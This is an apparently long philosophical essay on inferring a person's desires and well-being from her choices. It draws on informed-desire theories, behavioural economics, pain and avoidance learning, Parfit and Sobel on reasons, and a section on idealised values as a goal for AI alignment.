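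Rosati also questions the adviser's authority. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) reports her argument that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Ruth could reasonably ask why she should obey an adviser whom learning the facts has changed beyond recognition. Beaulieu (1997) reports a related complaint, that the theory identifies a person with her current motivations, though she may have ideals that conflict with them. For example, Ruth may be anxious and wish she weren't. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are part of her motivations, so an adviser constructed from those motivations would have the ideals too. This reply works for the ideals Ruth already has, but it gives her no reason to trust ideals she would acquire only by becoming better informed.

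Sobel suggests that the adviser might think the actual Ruth would be better off dead, because going back to being her might seem as bad to the adviser as severe brain damage seems to us. A defender can require the adviser to care about Ruth as she is, but this requirement adds a value to a theory that was meant to improve only Ruth's knowledge.

### The case for actual desires

Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, observes that philosophers who explain well-being in terms of desire had nearly all come to rely on informed desires, and argues for returning to actual ones. If Ruth's good depends on what she wants now, nobody has to imagine an adviser, and Rosati's and Sobel's difficulties don't arise.

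Cases of false belief threaten this view less than they seem to. The thirsty man wants to drink from the glass only to quench his thirst. His basic desire wasn't mistaken, and the poison won't satisfy it. A false belief might instead produce a basic desire. *Desires Based on False Beliefs* (2010) considers a man who wants Joe to suffer because he wrongly believes that Joe injured him. If he really wants whoever injured him to suffer, Joe's suffering doesn't give him what he wants. If he has come to want Joe to suffer even if Joe is innocent, learning the truth won't remove the desire. So an appeal to informed desires doesn't help in either case.

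Heathwood gave a similar defence of actual desires in 2005. Suppose someone wants to drink from a river without knowing that it is polluted. The drink would satisfy one desire, but the illness afterwards would frustrate many others, so the theory already implies that he is better off not drinking. The theory can also account for the pineapple case, since the person would want more pineapple as soon as he tasted it. Heathwood acknowledges that many philosophers consider defective desires a decisive objection to the theory.

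Murphy's view faces its hardest cases when ignorance shapes someone's basic desires but never frustrates them. A woman who grew up believing that women can't learn mathematics might never want to learn it, and might live contentedly without it. Her actual desires are satisfied, though she might have loved the subject. A defender of actual desires can say that another life would have satisfied more desires, but would then be counting desires she never had.

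Murphy's view would make observers' work easier. They could combine Ruth's basic desires with their own knowledge of the buses, and wouldn't need to predict how knowledge would change her. They would still have to separate her basic desires from her desires for means, which they often can't do from choices alone, as in the example of the café with the locked door.

### The same choices can lead to opposite ideals

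Let D stand for everything about Ruth's present desires and beliefs, and let I stand for an idealising procedure, such as Brandt's therapy. Her idealised desires are then

I(D)

Ruth's choices are evidence about her actual desires, D. The observer supplies I, the procedure for working out from D what she would ideally want. The choice of procedure is a normative assumption, like those needed to separate desires from mistakes. Even if Ruth's choices completely determined D, two observers using different procedures could reach different conclusions.

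Suppose that staying at the party is worth 6 to Ruth, all from friendship, and leaving is worth 8, all from rest. With σ at 1, she leaves on 88% of Fridays. Suppose also that the observer has somehow learned both numbers, not just the difference between them. Ruth doesn't know that her host is moving to Canada next month, and knowing this would raise the value of staying to 9. She also hasn't thought much about what matters to her. When she does, she commits to whichever concern seems greater at the time, and its weight doubles.

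One observer gives her the facts and then lets her reflect. Another lets her reflect and then gives her the facts.

| | Staying | Leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth now | 6 | 8 |
| *Facts first:* after the facts | 9 | 8 |
| then after reflection | 18 | 8 |
| *Reflection first:* after reflection | 6 | 16 |
| then after the facts | 9 | 16 |

Both observers start with the same choices, the same fact and the same kind of reflection, but one concludes that the ideal Ruth would stay and the other that she would leave. More reflection would increase their disagreement, because the Ruth each observer infers would double the concern she had already settled on.

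It is often sensible to learn the facts before reflecting, since reflecting on false beliefs wastes time. But news of a friend's departure can also sway a person's judgment of what matters, and many people would rather decide that before they hear the news. Nor can anyone learn all the facts before reflecting on any of them. The doubling rule is crude, and milder forms of reflection might not reverse the ranking. Still, the order can matter whenever reflection strengthens the leading concern and new facts can change which concern leads.

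A correct order could exist if Ruth has a good that is independent of her responses and her ideal self is just better at detecting it, because one procedure could then be more accurate than another. But according to a passage quoted in *Against Utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post about Sobel's paper, philosophers who idealise typically think that the ideal response is what makes something good for her. On that view, there is no separate fact to check the procedure against.

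Some conclusions don't depend on the procedure. If the news about Canada had raised the value of staying only to 7, both orders would have ended at 7 for staying and 16 for leaving. Hardly any reasonable procedure would leave the thirsty man wanting to drink the poison. An observer can infer an idealised desire with some confidence when every procedure she takes seriously produces the same result.

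### How economists look for better choices

Economists face the same problem when they advise governments about people who may be choosing badly. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences from *normative preferences*, which represent a person's true interests, and lists five signs that the two may differ.

Passive choice is the clearest case in which choices may not reveal what people want. At four American companies, between 25% and 43% of new employees were in the retirement savings plan after six months when they had to sign up. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them leave, between 86% and 96% were in the plan. The change in enrollment procedure is unlikely to have changed how much so many people wanted to save for retirement.

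Complexity is another sign that a choice may not reflect what a better-informed self would want. Participation in retirement plans was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten additional funds on the menu. People also choose less reliably when they have little experience, and most people retire only once. Marketing can distort choices as well. Funds that track the same American share index charge fees that differ by a factor of ten, and differences in service don't explain this. The last sign is that the choice involves a trade-off between present and future, as with the unused gym membership.

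Beshears and colleagues describe six ways to estimate normative preferences anyway. Each relies on an assumption that the choices themselves can't fully test.

| Approach | What the economist does | What she must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Structural estimation | Fits a model that includes both preferences and errors | The model is right, and she knows which parts of it deserve respect |
| Active decisions | Makes people choose by a deadline, with no default | Inertia caused the error |
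| Asymptotic choice | Gives more weight to experienced people | Conditions are stable, and experience corrects mistakes |
| Aggregated choices | Averages over many people | Individual errors roughly cancel out |
| Self-reports | Asks people what they want | Their answers reflect their goals at least partly |
| Informed preferences | Gives more weight to experts and educated choosers | Education informs people without indoctrinating them, and experts have no conflict of interest |

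The evidence that people learn from experience is quite good in some areas. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee makes someone a third less likely to pay it again the next month. This suggests that beginners pay fees by mistake. Averaging people's choices is less reliable, because people often make the same mistakes. Workers on average consider their own employer's shares safer than a diversified fund, so the average portfolio reflects that mistake too.

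Self-reports can contradict behaviour for a long time. At one company, two-thirds of the employees surveyed said they were saving too little, and a third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. An economist has to decide whether the employees' words or their savings better represent what they want, and neither source of evidence can settle that.

Beshears and colleagues don't choose between the six approaches. They suggest that governments give advice only when the measures tend to agree, and leave people free to ignore it. They think governments should withdraw when the measures conflict.

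### Setting suspect choices aside

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to help people who choose inconsistently, without guessing at their underlying aims. They separate the options a person chooses between from the conditions under which she chooses, such as the wording of the options. A person *unambiguously* chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the conditions. If the wording sometimes changes which one she chooses, she unambiguously chooses neither over the other.

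This relation can't form a cycle. Suppose Ruth unambiguously chose x over y, y over z, and z over x. If someone offered her all three, she could never choose any of them, because she unambiguously chose one of the other two over each. This contradicts Bernheim and Rangel's assumption that she always chooses something.

When conflicting choices leave too much undecided, they propose discarding any choice in which the person misunderstood her options. Suppose a man picks x when he hears both options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that he had to read it in a dark room, we should go by his choice of x. Similarly, American visitors to Britain often look only to the left before stepping into the road, though they know that traffic comes from the right. This does not show that they are indifferent to being hit.

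The rule would discard Ruth's choices on the Fridays when she was wrong about the last bus and keep those from the Fridays when she had the timetable. An observer who knew exactly what she believed could instead redescribe her options, as Thoma recommends, but Bernheim and Rangel suspect that this is usually beyond present science. If Ruth was wrong every Friday, the rule would discard all her choices. For extreme cases such as dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people whose judgement is sound, which requires deciding who counts as similar.

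The rule uses evidence from outside the choices, such as tests of knowledge or brain scans, to decide which choices to trust. It works best for plain misunderstandings. But suppose that on Thursday Ruth prefers to leave Friday's party at ten, and at ten on Friday she prefers to stay. Some people would trust Thursday's choice because she made it calmly, and others Friday's because she could feel what she was giving up. Bernheim and Rangel say that patterns of choice alone can't settle which one to trust.

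We might ask Ruth which of her choices she wants us to follow. But her answer would be another choice made under particular conditions, since she would be calm if we asked on Thursday and excited if we asked on Friday. We could ask her which answer to respect, but then we would need to ask about that answer too, and Bernheim and Rangel see no logical place to stop. The same problem arises if we let Ruth choose whether to learn the facts first or reflect first.

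Bernheim later defended defining welfare by choice, arguing that inferring well-being from choices and measuring it directly both face serious conceptual difficulties. This approach avoids constructing an ideal Ruth, but it leaves out desires that none of her choices express, such as a taste for a fruit she has never tried.

### Idealised desires as a goal for AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed in 2004 that a very powerful AI should be guided by humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

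Yudkowsky anticipated some of the problems with harder cases. The AI would act on wishes that converge when it extrapolates them, and hold back where people's wishes conflict or where it can't predict how they would develop. If we treat the two orders in Ruth's case as equally good, her wishes about the party don't converge, so the AI would leave her alone. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to extrapolate people's wishes in the way those people would want. This runs into the regress that Bernheim and Rangel describe, because the AI needs a procedure to work out which procedure people would want, and somebody has to write the first one.

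In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith doubts that a person's present attitudes single out one ideal version of her, since many processes of growth and reflection seem acceptable and may lead to different ideal selves. He also imagines a vastly enhanced successor to himself, whose values might strike him as alien, and asks why he should defer to it. He suggests that people may at some point have to decide what to value and which processes to trust, with no fact about their ideal selves to determine the answer. If he is right, a machine couldn't infer Ruth's true ideal from her past choices, because she hasn't settled on one yet.

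In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether preferences should be the starting point. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, often when they have to decide. The table above gave friendship 6 and rest 8, but Ruth may have no fixed way to trade one for the other. She might think that a friend deserves a proper goodbye and that she owes it to herself to be fit for the exam, and find that neither consideration outweighs the other. A reward function gives every option a single number, so it can't represent values that she has never compared on a common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that learning a reward function suits narrow tasks, where people are willing to make such trade-offs.

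Their alternative is to align an AI system with standards for its role, just as we expect a good assistant to behave in certain ways whoever the client is. The people the system affects would negotiate these standards. An assistant could then tell Ruth about her host's move because a good assistant passes on important news. It wouldn't first have to work out what a perfectly informed Ruth would do.

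The negotiation makes the normative assumption public and lets people argue about it, which is an advantage over leaving it inside an algorithm. The assistant still has to judge which news Ruth would consider important, so it can't ignore her preferences. The negotiation is also a procedure, so its result may depend on who takes part and what they learn before they start. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a broad research agenda, not a decisive argument for any one thesis.

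## Does the desire to escape pain defeat the inference?

Several objections to inferring desires from choices start from pain, even though pain can make a person's motive obvious. If Ruth has a toothache and leaves a party to find a dentist, it is easy to see why. But if people act only to relieve whatever is bothering them now, their choices may reveal nothing about their lasting aims. Someone running from pain may not want to be where she ends up. If she always avoids pain, her choices never show how much it would have hurt. People in pain also choose differently from people who merely expect it. Derek Parfit's argument from agony is easy to confuse with these objections, but it is about what people have reason to do.

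### Present unease

John Locke at first accepted the usual view that people pursue the greatest good they can see. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom*, he changed his mind after his friend William Molyneux criticised his account. In *An Essay, Book II, Chapter XXI*, he argues that people change what they are doing only because of some present *uneasiness*, usually the most pressing one they feel. For Locke, desire is itself an uneasiness at the lack of something good. Bodily pain always brings an equally strong desire for relief, but an absent good may cause no unease at all. A man can agree that wealth is better than poverty and still do nothing about it, because poverty doesn't bother him.

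Locke's main example is a drunkard who knows that he is losing his health and his money. Between drinking bouts he resolves to stop, but at the usual hour he misses his friends and his wine and goes back to the tavern. Suppose that in the morning the thought of his health causes him an unease of 8 and the thought of missing his friends an unease of 1. By evening, the unease about his health has fallen to 2 and the unease about missing his friends has risen to 5. An observer who saw only his evenings would conclude that he values his friends' company above his health, and one who saw only his mornings would conclude the opposite.

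An observer who sees both can treat unease as an internal state that rewards depend on, like hunger, and learn how it changes with the time of day. The future also affects present unease through worry. If Ruth's worry about tomorrow is always 0.9 times what she stands to lose, Locke's account predicts the same choices as the standard model with γ at 0.9. The two differ when worry isn't proportional to what is at stake, as with the drunkard. So Locke's account gives the observer good reason to distrust an inference from a single choice, but much less reason to distrust one from a long record of choices made in known conditions.

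Locke also thought that people can usually suspend a desire and examine it before they act, so the most pressing unease determines their choice "for the most part, but not always". Interpreters have worried that something must move a person to suspend her desire, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends his later view as coherent. If he is right about suspension, the choices Ruth makes after thinking it over are better evidence of her lasting aims than those she makes while clutching her jaw.

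Some people make the stronger claim that every desire aims at one's own pleasure or relief. On this view, Ruth really wants to stop worrying, not for her sister to recover. Joseph Butler gave the classic reply in the eighteenth century, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*. He distinguished self-love, a general desire for one's own happiness, from particular appetites and affections for external things, such as food, honour or a friend's good. He argued that without an appetite for food, nobody would enjoy eating it more than swallowing a stone. The pleasure depends on the appetite, so the appetite can't just be a desire for the pleasure. He also pointed out that people knowingly ruin themselves for revenge or friendship, which is hard to explain as a calculated pursuit of their own advantage.

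Butler's argument about the stone isn't conclusive. Some pleasures need no earlier appetite. *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire* (Heathwood, 2007) quotes Sidgwick's remark that many pleasures of sight, hearing and smell came to him without any previous desire that he could detect. And someone might pursue the things she has an appetite for only because getting them is pleasant. But we can test the claim that Ruth wants only relief by offering her a pill that would make her forget that her sister is ill, and so end her worry. If the claim were true, the pill would suit her better than ringing the hospital. If she refuses it, a defender of the claim can say that the thought of forgetting distresses her even more, but he will need a new source of distress each time she turns down an easy way to feel better.

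Butler's reply counts against Locke's claim that "all that we desire, is only to be happy", but it doesn't show that Locke was wrong about what causes action. Worry may make Ruth pick up the phone, even though what she wants is for her sister to be well. The reply works least well for bodily pain, because someone with toothache mostly wants the pain to stop, and that isn't an external thing like food. But wanting pain to stop is still a desire, and choices can be evidence of it.

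### Leaving without wanting to arrive

Ruth leaves a warm house for a cold street because she has a toothache. She would have gone almost anywhere with a dentist, so an observer would be wrong to conclude that she likes cold streets.

In the simplest version of this problem, an agent is in a room that gives a reward of −1 at every step, whatever the agent does. A second agent is in an identical room but gets +1 at every step. If neither can leave, they behave identically, because adding 2 to every reward raises the value of every action by the same amount. An observer could not tell from their behaviour that one is suffering and the other is content.

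Suppose we add a door that leads out permanently, to something worth 0. With γ at 0.9, staying forever is worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10 to the first agent and +10 to the second, so the first leaves at once and the second stays. Their choices here therefore reveal something about the constant that choices in the earlier environments left undetermined.

The observer can draw this conclusion only if she knows what leaving is worth. The table shows what each agent does if leaving is worth something else.

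| Value of the exit | Agent with −1 per step | Agent with +1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | Stays | Stays |
| 0 | Leaves | Stays |
| 20 | Leaves | Leaves |

Whether someone stays in a situation or leaves it depends on the alternatives as well as on how the situation feels. A prisoner who stays in his cell when the door is open may be comfortable, or he may expect the guards to shoot him. Someone who leaves a pleasant party may have somewhere better to go. Anchor actions raise the same problem, since a wrong assumption about one reward distorts the estimates of the others.

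People rarely have an exit whose worth is known, but a general anaesthetic comes fairly close. Suppose Ruth chooses to be unconscious for an hour at the dentist's, and the rest of her life will go the same way whether she is awake or not. Everything after the hour cancels out, so her choice compares the hour with feeling nothing. If feeling nothing is worth 0, the hour would have been worth less than 0 to her. But the observer has to be sure that Ruth isn't just avoiding boredom. If she had refused the anaesthetic, the observer would have to be sure that she wasn't too frightened to take it even though the hour would be awful.

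It is often easier to find out whether someone cares where she ends up. Suppose Ruth has a toothache, and being at the party is worth −5 to her, while the street and the garden are each worth 0. Another guest wants to smoke in the street, so the street is worth 5 to him, and the party and the garden are each worth 0. If the street is the only way out, both leave equally often. If the garden door is open too, Ruth chooses between the street and the garden at random, while the smoker chooses the street over the garden more than 99% of the time when σ is 1. A painkiller would also distinguish them, because it would keep Ruth at the party and make no difference to the smoker.

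These tests don't show how the desire feels. A guest who found every place except the party equally delightful would leave just as Ruth does, and would also choose between the street and the garden at random. Unless there were an exit whose value the observer already knew, she couldn't tell from their choices which of them was miserable. She could look at their faces, but then she would no longer be inferring from choices alone.

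### Pain that never comes

Psychologists distinguish *escape learning*, in which an animal learns to end a pain that has started, from *avoidance learning*, in which it learns to prevent the pain. In the early 1950s, Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne put dogs in a box divided by a barrier. A signal came on, and several seconds later the floor gave a strong shock that lasted until the dog jumped the barrier. The dogs soon learned to jump once the shock began, and then to jump at the signal, before the shock. In related experiments, many dogs kept jumping for hundreds of trials after the experimenters turned off the shocks.

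In those later trials, the dog could not find out that the shock was off, because it always jumped the barrier before the shock was due. An observer who saw only these trials would see a healthy dog jump a barrier and nothing else happen. If she assumed that the dog knew the shock was off, she would have to conclude that it enjoyed jumping.

The psychologist O. H. Mowrer explained avoidance by saying that the signal frightens the animal and that jumping brings relief from the fear. This is very close to Locke's view. But in 1966 Richard Herrnstein and Philip Hineline gave rats shocks at unpredictable moments with no warning signal. Pressing a lever made shocks less frequent for a while, and most of the rats learned to press it. So an animal can learn to reduce future pain even when its action doesn't turn off any particular signal. (One could still suppose that the rats were anxious all the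 time and that pressing calmed them, which would be hard to test.)

When an agent avoids a pain successfully, the observer can still learn how bad it is from what the agent gives up to prevent it. Let D be the *disvalue* of the pain, meaning how much reward it takes away, and q the probability that it will happen. If an agent pays c for a precaution that removes the risk, and does so to avoid the pain, then

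qD > c

so D must be greater than c/q. Suppose Ruth has a tooth that gives her a 1 in 4 chance of an abscess, and she goes to the dentist although the visit costs her 2. The abscess must then have a disvalue above 8. If she would have stayed at home had the visit cost 3, its disvalue is below 12. By varying the cost, the observer can narrow the range as far as she likes without Ruth ever having an abscess.

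The calculation uses Ruth's estimate of the probability, which may be wrong. If she thinks the chance of an abscess is 1 in 2, the same choices put D between 4 and 6. Choices about one risk reveal only the product qD, so the observer needs to know what Ruth believes, or to offer her precautions against risks whose probabilities she can check. The visit may also relieve her worry. If that relief is worth 1 to her, paying 2 shows only that 0.25D is greater than 1, and D could be as low as 4. A precaution that costs nothing reveals very little, because a person would take it to avoid slight discomfort as readily as to avoid agony.

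### Choosing in pain and choosing beforehand

The calculation also assumes that Ruth knows how bad the pain would be. Suppose a pain has a disvalue of 10, and a precaution costing 0.5 would remove a 1 in 10 chance of it. The precaution is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, so she ought to take it. But Ruth is calm and predicts a disvalue of only 3, so she values the precaution at 0.3 and declines it. Then the pain comes, and she pays 8 for complete relief.

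An observer who trusted both choices could not find a value of D that fits them. Declining the precaution implies that 0.1D is less than 0.5, so D is below 5, but giving up 8 for relief implies that D is at least 8.

This has two natural explanations. Ruth may have two reward functions, a calm one that gives the pain a disvalue of 3 and one she acquires in pain that gives it 10. Or she may have one reward function, with D at 10, and have made a bad prediction. If she made a bad prediction, a friend who knew better should have talked her into the precaution, but if she has two reward functions, the friend has to decide which one to serve.

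One complication favours the second explanation. Suppose calm Ruth gives the pain a disvalue of 3 but knows that she would pay 8 to end it. From her calm point of view, she would be paying 8 to avoid a loss of 3. The risk therefore costs her 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, which is more than 0.5, so she should take the precaution to stop herself from overpaying later. Since she declined, she probably didn't foresee what she would do, which is a prediction error even if she has two reward functions.

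A new choice could distinguish the explanations. Suppose we tell Ruth truthfully that she would pay 8 for relief if she were in pain, and offer her a free way to commit to refusing it. If she has two reward functions, she should accept, because this cuts the expected loss from the risk to 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. If she has one and now realises that the pain is worth −10 to her, she should decline and take the precaution.

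The economist George Loewenstein argued in *Out of Control* (1996) that people regularly misjudge states such as pain, hunger and craving, which he called *visceral*. Such a state crowds out other concerns while it lasts, but people who aren't in it give it too little weight. He discussed a study of childbirth by Jay Christensen-Szalanski (1984), who asked 18 women at several points whether they wanted anaesthesia. About a month before labour, most of them preferred to avoid it. During active labour many changed their minds, and a month after the birth they again tended to prefer going without.

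If the women had underestimated the pain, that would explain the first change. The change back is harder to explain this way, because by then they knew what labour was like. Either their memory of the pain had faded, or they had always had reasons to object to anaesthesia and the pain overrode those reasons only while it lasted. Their preferences at these times don't show which explanation is right, and the study was small.

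Daniel Read and Loewenstein tested memory more directly in *Enduring Pain for Money* (1999). They asked people how much money they would want for holding a hand in ice-cold water. Some had felt a short sample of the cold just before naming a price, some had felt it a week earlier, and others had not felt it at all. People who had just felt the cold asked for more than the others, even though those who had felt it a week earlier had the same information. This suggests that knowing about a pain isn't enough to make someone weigh it as heavily as she does when it is fresh. It doesn't show which price was right, since people whose hands still ached might have asked for too much.

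The best-known figures come from a study of hunger. Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) asked roughly 200 office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack to receive a week later. Some would receive it in the late afternoon, when people are usually hungry, and some just after lunch. The researchers also varied whether people were hungry when they chose. The table gives the percentage in each group who chose an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar.

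| | Hungry when choosing | Not hungry when choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Would be hungry when it arrived | 78% | 56% |
| Would not be hungry when it arrived | 42% | 26% |

People took their future hunger into account. Among those who weren't hungry when they chose, 56% picked an unhealthy snack for a time when they expected to be hungry, and 26% picked one for a time after lunch. But their hunger when choosing also affected what they picked, even though it would be gone by the time the snack arrived.

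Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin call this *projection bias* in a paper of 2003, and describe it with a simple formula. A person's predicted reward is

(1 − α) × (reward in the future state) + α × (reward in the present state)

where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0, she predicts correctly, and if α is 1, she assumes that she will always feel as she does now. For Ruth, relief is worth 10 in pain and 0 when she is calm. Her prediction of 3 means that (1 − α) × 10 = 3, so α is 0.7.

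The three economists treat α as the size of a mistake. But the same formula could describe someone who predicts her hunger perfectly and deliberately gives her present tastes some weight when choosing for the future. The snack choices fit both descriptions. An observer could tell them apart by asking people to predict their later choices and rewarding accurate predictions. If calm Ruth says she would never pay more than 3 for relief and then pays 8, her prediction was wrong, whatever her values are. If she says she would pay 8 but would be foolish to do so, and then pays 8, she predicted correctly and disagrees with her future self.

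An observer who has a good model of how Ruth predicts can use the conflict between her two choices to work out how far off her prediction was. Otherwise, the observer has a lower limit of 8 and an upper limit of 5, which no value can satisfy.

### Reasons to avoid agony

Parfit (2001) distinguishes *desire-based* theories, which hold that all reasons for action come from our desires or aims, from *value-based* theories, which hold that these reasons come from facts about what is worth wanting or doing. He later argued that agony refutes desire-based theories. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, quotes this argument from a draft of *On What Matters* and replies to it.

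Parfit imagines knowing that a future event will put him in agony and, after thinking it over as carefully as anyone could, still having no desire to avoid the agony. Desire-based theories imply that he would then have no reason to avoid it. But surely he would have a reason, so the theories are false.

One might object that a state wouldn't be agony unless the person in it strongly wanted it to stop. Parfit agrees that the person will want this when the agony comes, but says he may not want it now. Parfit thinks his opponents can't appeal to that future desire, because their theories base reasons only on present desires.

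Sobel accepts that we all have reason to avoid future agony, and argues that a desire-based theory can explain it. Under the *Reasons Transfer Principle* he proposes, anyone who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to help bring it about. Once Parfit is in agony, he will have a reason to escape it because he will want to, so he has a reason now to prevent it. The principle requires people to take account of what they will want, but it doesn't require them to want anything in particular.

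Parfit might answer that a theory with such a principle is no longer desire-based, since it can require people to care about something they don't care about. Sobel points out that desire-based theories already have requirements that don't depend on what a person wants, and may, for example, require her preferences to be consistent whether or not she cares about consistency. If the principle did mean that the theory could no longer be called desire-based, he thinks its supporters should give up the name rather than the theory, because every reason would still come from concerns that people have no reason to have.

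The principle is hardest to defend when a person rejects her future desires. If Ruth knew that she would become cruel and want to hurt people, the principle as stated would give her a reason to help her later self hurt them. Sobel sets such cases aside and admits that his wording stands in for something more precise. An exception for desires the person now rejects would deal with Ruth's cruelty, but it wouldn't satisfy Parfit, who thinks future agony gives a person a reason to avoid it even if she now despises the person she will be. Sobel's reply still seems to succeed in the ordinary case, in which a person simply fails to care.

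Sharon Street gives a bolder reply in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). The title refers to a man Parfit invented, who cares about his pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he doesn't care at all about those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this man is plainly irrational. Street argues that if his attitudes really were coherent, he would be very strange but not mistaken, and he would have no reason to avoid Tuesday's agony.

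How we should see the man depends on the details of the case. According to the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street considers a version in which his preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets having scheduled a painful operation for that day. His earlier selves are in effect plotting to make his Tuesday self suffer if that would spare them. He then looks less like a coherent eccentric and more like several people who share a body, which makes him easier to understand, because people do sacrifice others for their own comfort.

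An observer can still infer what the man wants. Suppose that on Monday he turns down a free precaution against certain agony on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he pays 8 for relief. On other days he takes sensible precautions against similar pains. If the observer knows that he understands the calendar and expects the pain to hurt, his choices show quite clearly that on Monday he gives Tuesday's pain no weight. Whether he has a reason to care is a separate question. If Parfit is right that he does, the man lacks a desire he has reason to have, but the observer's account of his desires is still correct.

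An observer who confused the two questions might argue that everyone has reason to avoid agony, so the man must want to avoid it, so he must have lost track of the date. Her conclusion is a sensible first guess because people nearly always do want to avoid future agony, but it is a guess about human psychology, and evidence about the man could overturn it. The argument about reasons matters more when someone decides what to do with the inferred reward function. A machine that acted on the man's Monday desires would book the operation for Tuesday. Parfit would want the machine to object, and so would Sobel if the Transfer Principle is right.

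The standard model already contains something similar to Sobel's principle, since the value of a present action includes discounted future rewards. But the discount factor γ only describes how much the agent cares about its future, not how much it ought to care. To represent Parfit's man, we would have to give Tuesdays a weight of 0 and discount other days as usual.

### Is pain bad because it is unwanted?

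Parfit and Sobel agree that no sensation is bad in itself, though other philosophers dispute this. In the passages Sobel quotes, Parfit says that what is bad about pain is the state of having a sensation we dislike, and that we have no reason to like or dislike any sensation. They disagree about whether disliking is a kind of desire. Parfit thinks it isn't, partly because we can want a future pain not to happen but can only dislike a pain we are having. Sobel replies that this shows only that disliking differs from some desires, because there might be a kind of desire that is always about what one is feeling now.

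The dispute also bears on an older argument against desire-based theories, which Tanyi (2011) sets out in *Sobel on Pleasure, Reason, and Desire*. The argument is that desires rest on reasons and can pass those reasons on, but can't add any of their own. Sobel offers likings and dislikings of present sensations as a counterexample. If Ruth dislikes the throbbing in her jaw for no reason, and disliking is a desire, then at least one desire doesn't rest on a reason.

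Heathwood holds that unpleasantness depends on desire. On his account, a sensation is unpleasant at a certain time if and only if the person having it wants, at that time and for its own sake, that this very sensation not be occurring. The account specifies "for its own sake" because someone who cleans a wound with alcohol may want to feel the sting only as a sign that the alcohol is working. The desire has to exist at the same time as the sensation because people can look forward to a taste and then hate it. It must also be about that particular sensation, since a person might wish she were smelling roses without noticing that she already is.

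His account covers unpleasantness rather than pain, because a mild itch is unpleasant without being painful. He doesn't think this makes the account less important for ethics. A torturer who used only itchy jumpers, rotten food and near-suffocation might cause no pain in the strict sense, but anyone who objects to inflicting pain would object to her too.

One advantage of the account is that it explains what very different sensations have in common. Nausea, toothache and itching don't feel alike, but people want all of them to stop. It also explains why pleasantness and unpleasantness are opposites, since wanting something to occur is the opposite of wanting it not to.

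The main objection is that the account gets the explanation backwards. Ruth seems to want her toothache to stop because it is unpleasant. If being unpleasant just means that she wants it to stop, then she wants it to stop because she wants it to stop, which Stuart Rachels called nonsense. Heathwood replies that the ordinary explanation works well for desires about the future. Ruth wants to avoid a toothache next week because she knows that, if she had one, she would want it to stop. He accepts that her current toothache is unpleasant because she wants it to stop, and admits that this is less intuitive. He still prefers this answer because otherwise unpleasantness would have to be either a basic quality that nobody can explain or a matter of value.

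The rival view is that unpleasantness is a quality of the experience, which makes people want the experience to end. We don't seem able to tell from choices which view is right. On either view, Ruth pays 8 for relief, takes precautions when she predicts well, and leaves the party at nine. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia say that they feel pain but don't mind it, and they may make no effort to escape it. Both views can explain this behavior. On Heathwood's view, their pain isn't unpleasant, because they don't want it to stop. On the rival view, it has lost the unpleasant quality that would have made them want it to stop.

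Refuting Heathwood would require a sensation that someone wants for its own sake and still finds unpleasant. Fred Feldman proposed a researcher who makes himself dizzy to study dizziness and gradually comes to want the feeling for its own sake, though it is as unpleasant as ever. Heathwood answers that if the researcher is really attracted to the sensation itself, he likes it and so finds it pleasant. Feldman and Heathwood agree that an observer would see the researcher spin round and refuse medicine for his dizziness, and they disagree only about how to describe the experience.

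The two views differ over what a price for relief measures. If Heathwood is right, and if a sensation is more unpleasant the more strongly the person wants it to stop, then the 8 that Ruth pays measures fairly directly how unpleasant her toothache is. On the rival view, the price is indirect evidence, and could mislead if something weakened her desire for relief without making the experience less unpleasant. Even on Heathwood's view, the price measures how unpleasant the toothache is only while Ruth has it. What she would have paid the week before depends on how well she could imagine it and how much she cared.

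## Do agents want the reward that trained them?

A toothache makes Ruth want relief. It also trains her, since she will probably brush more carefully afterwards, and in this second role the pain is a reward signal. A reward signal can shape an agent's desires without becoming the thing it desires, so an agent trained by a signal doesn't necessarily come to want as much of it as possible, or as little as possible if the signal is pain.

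### How a signal changes later choices

*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) describes a 1992 experiment on monkeys by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues. A monkey got apple juice if it pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. The right lever gave nothing. At first the monkeys pressed both levers rather erratically, and the dopamine cells in their brains became more active when the juice came. Later the monkeys pressed only the left lever, and the cells responded to the light instead of the juice.

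*Temporal-difference learning* explains this pattern. It works like the rule by which Ruth came to expect less from parties, except that the learner also counts what it expects to come next. When it moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward r, the prediction error is:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V is the learner's current estimate, and the learner corrects V(s) by part of the error. Haas's *Reinforcement learning* compares this to weather forecasting. If Monday's forecast gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday and Tuesday's gives 60%, the forecaster can lower Monday's estimate without waiting for Saturday.

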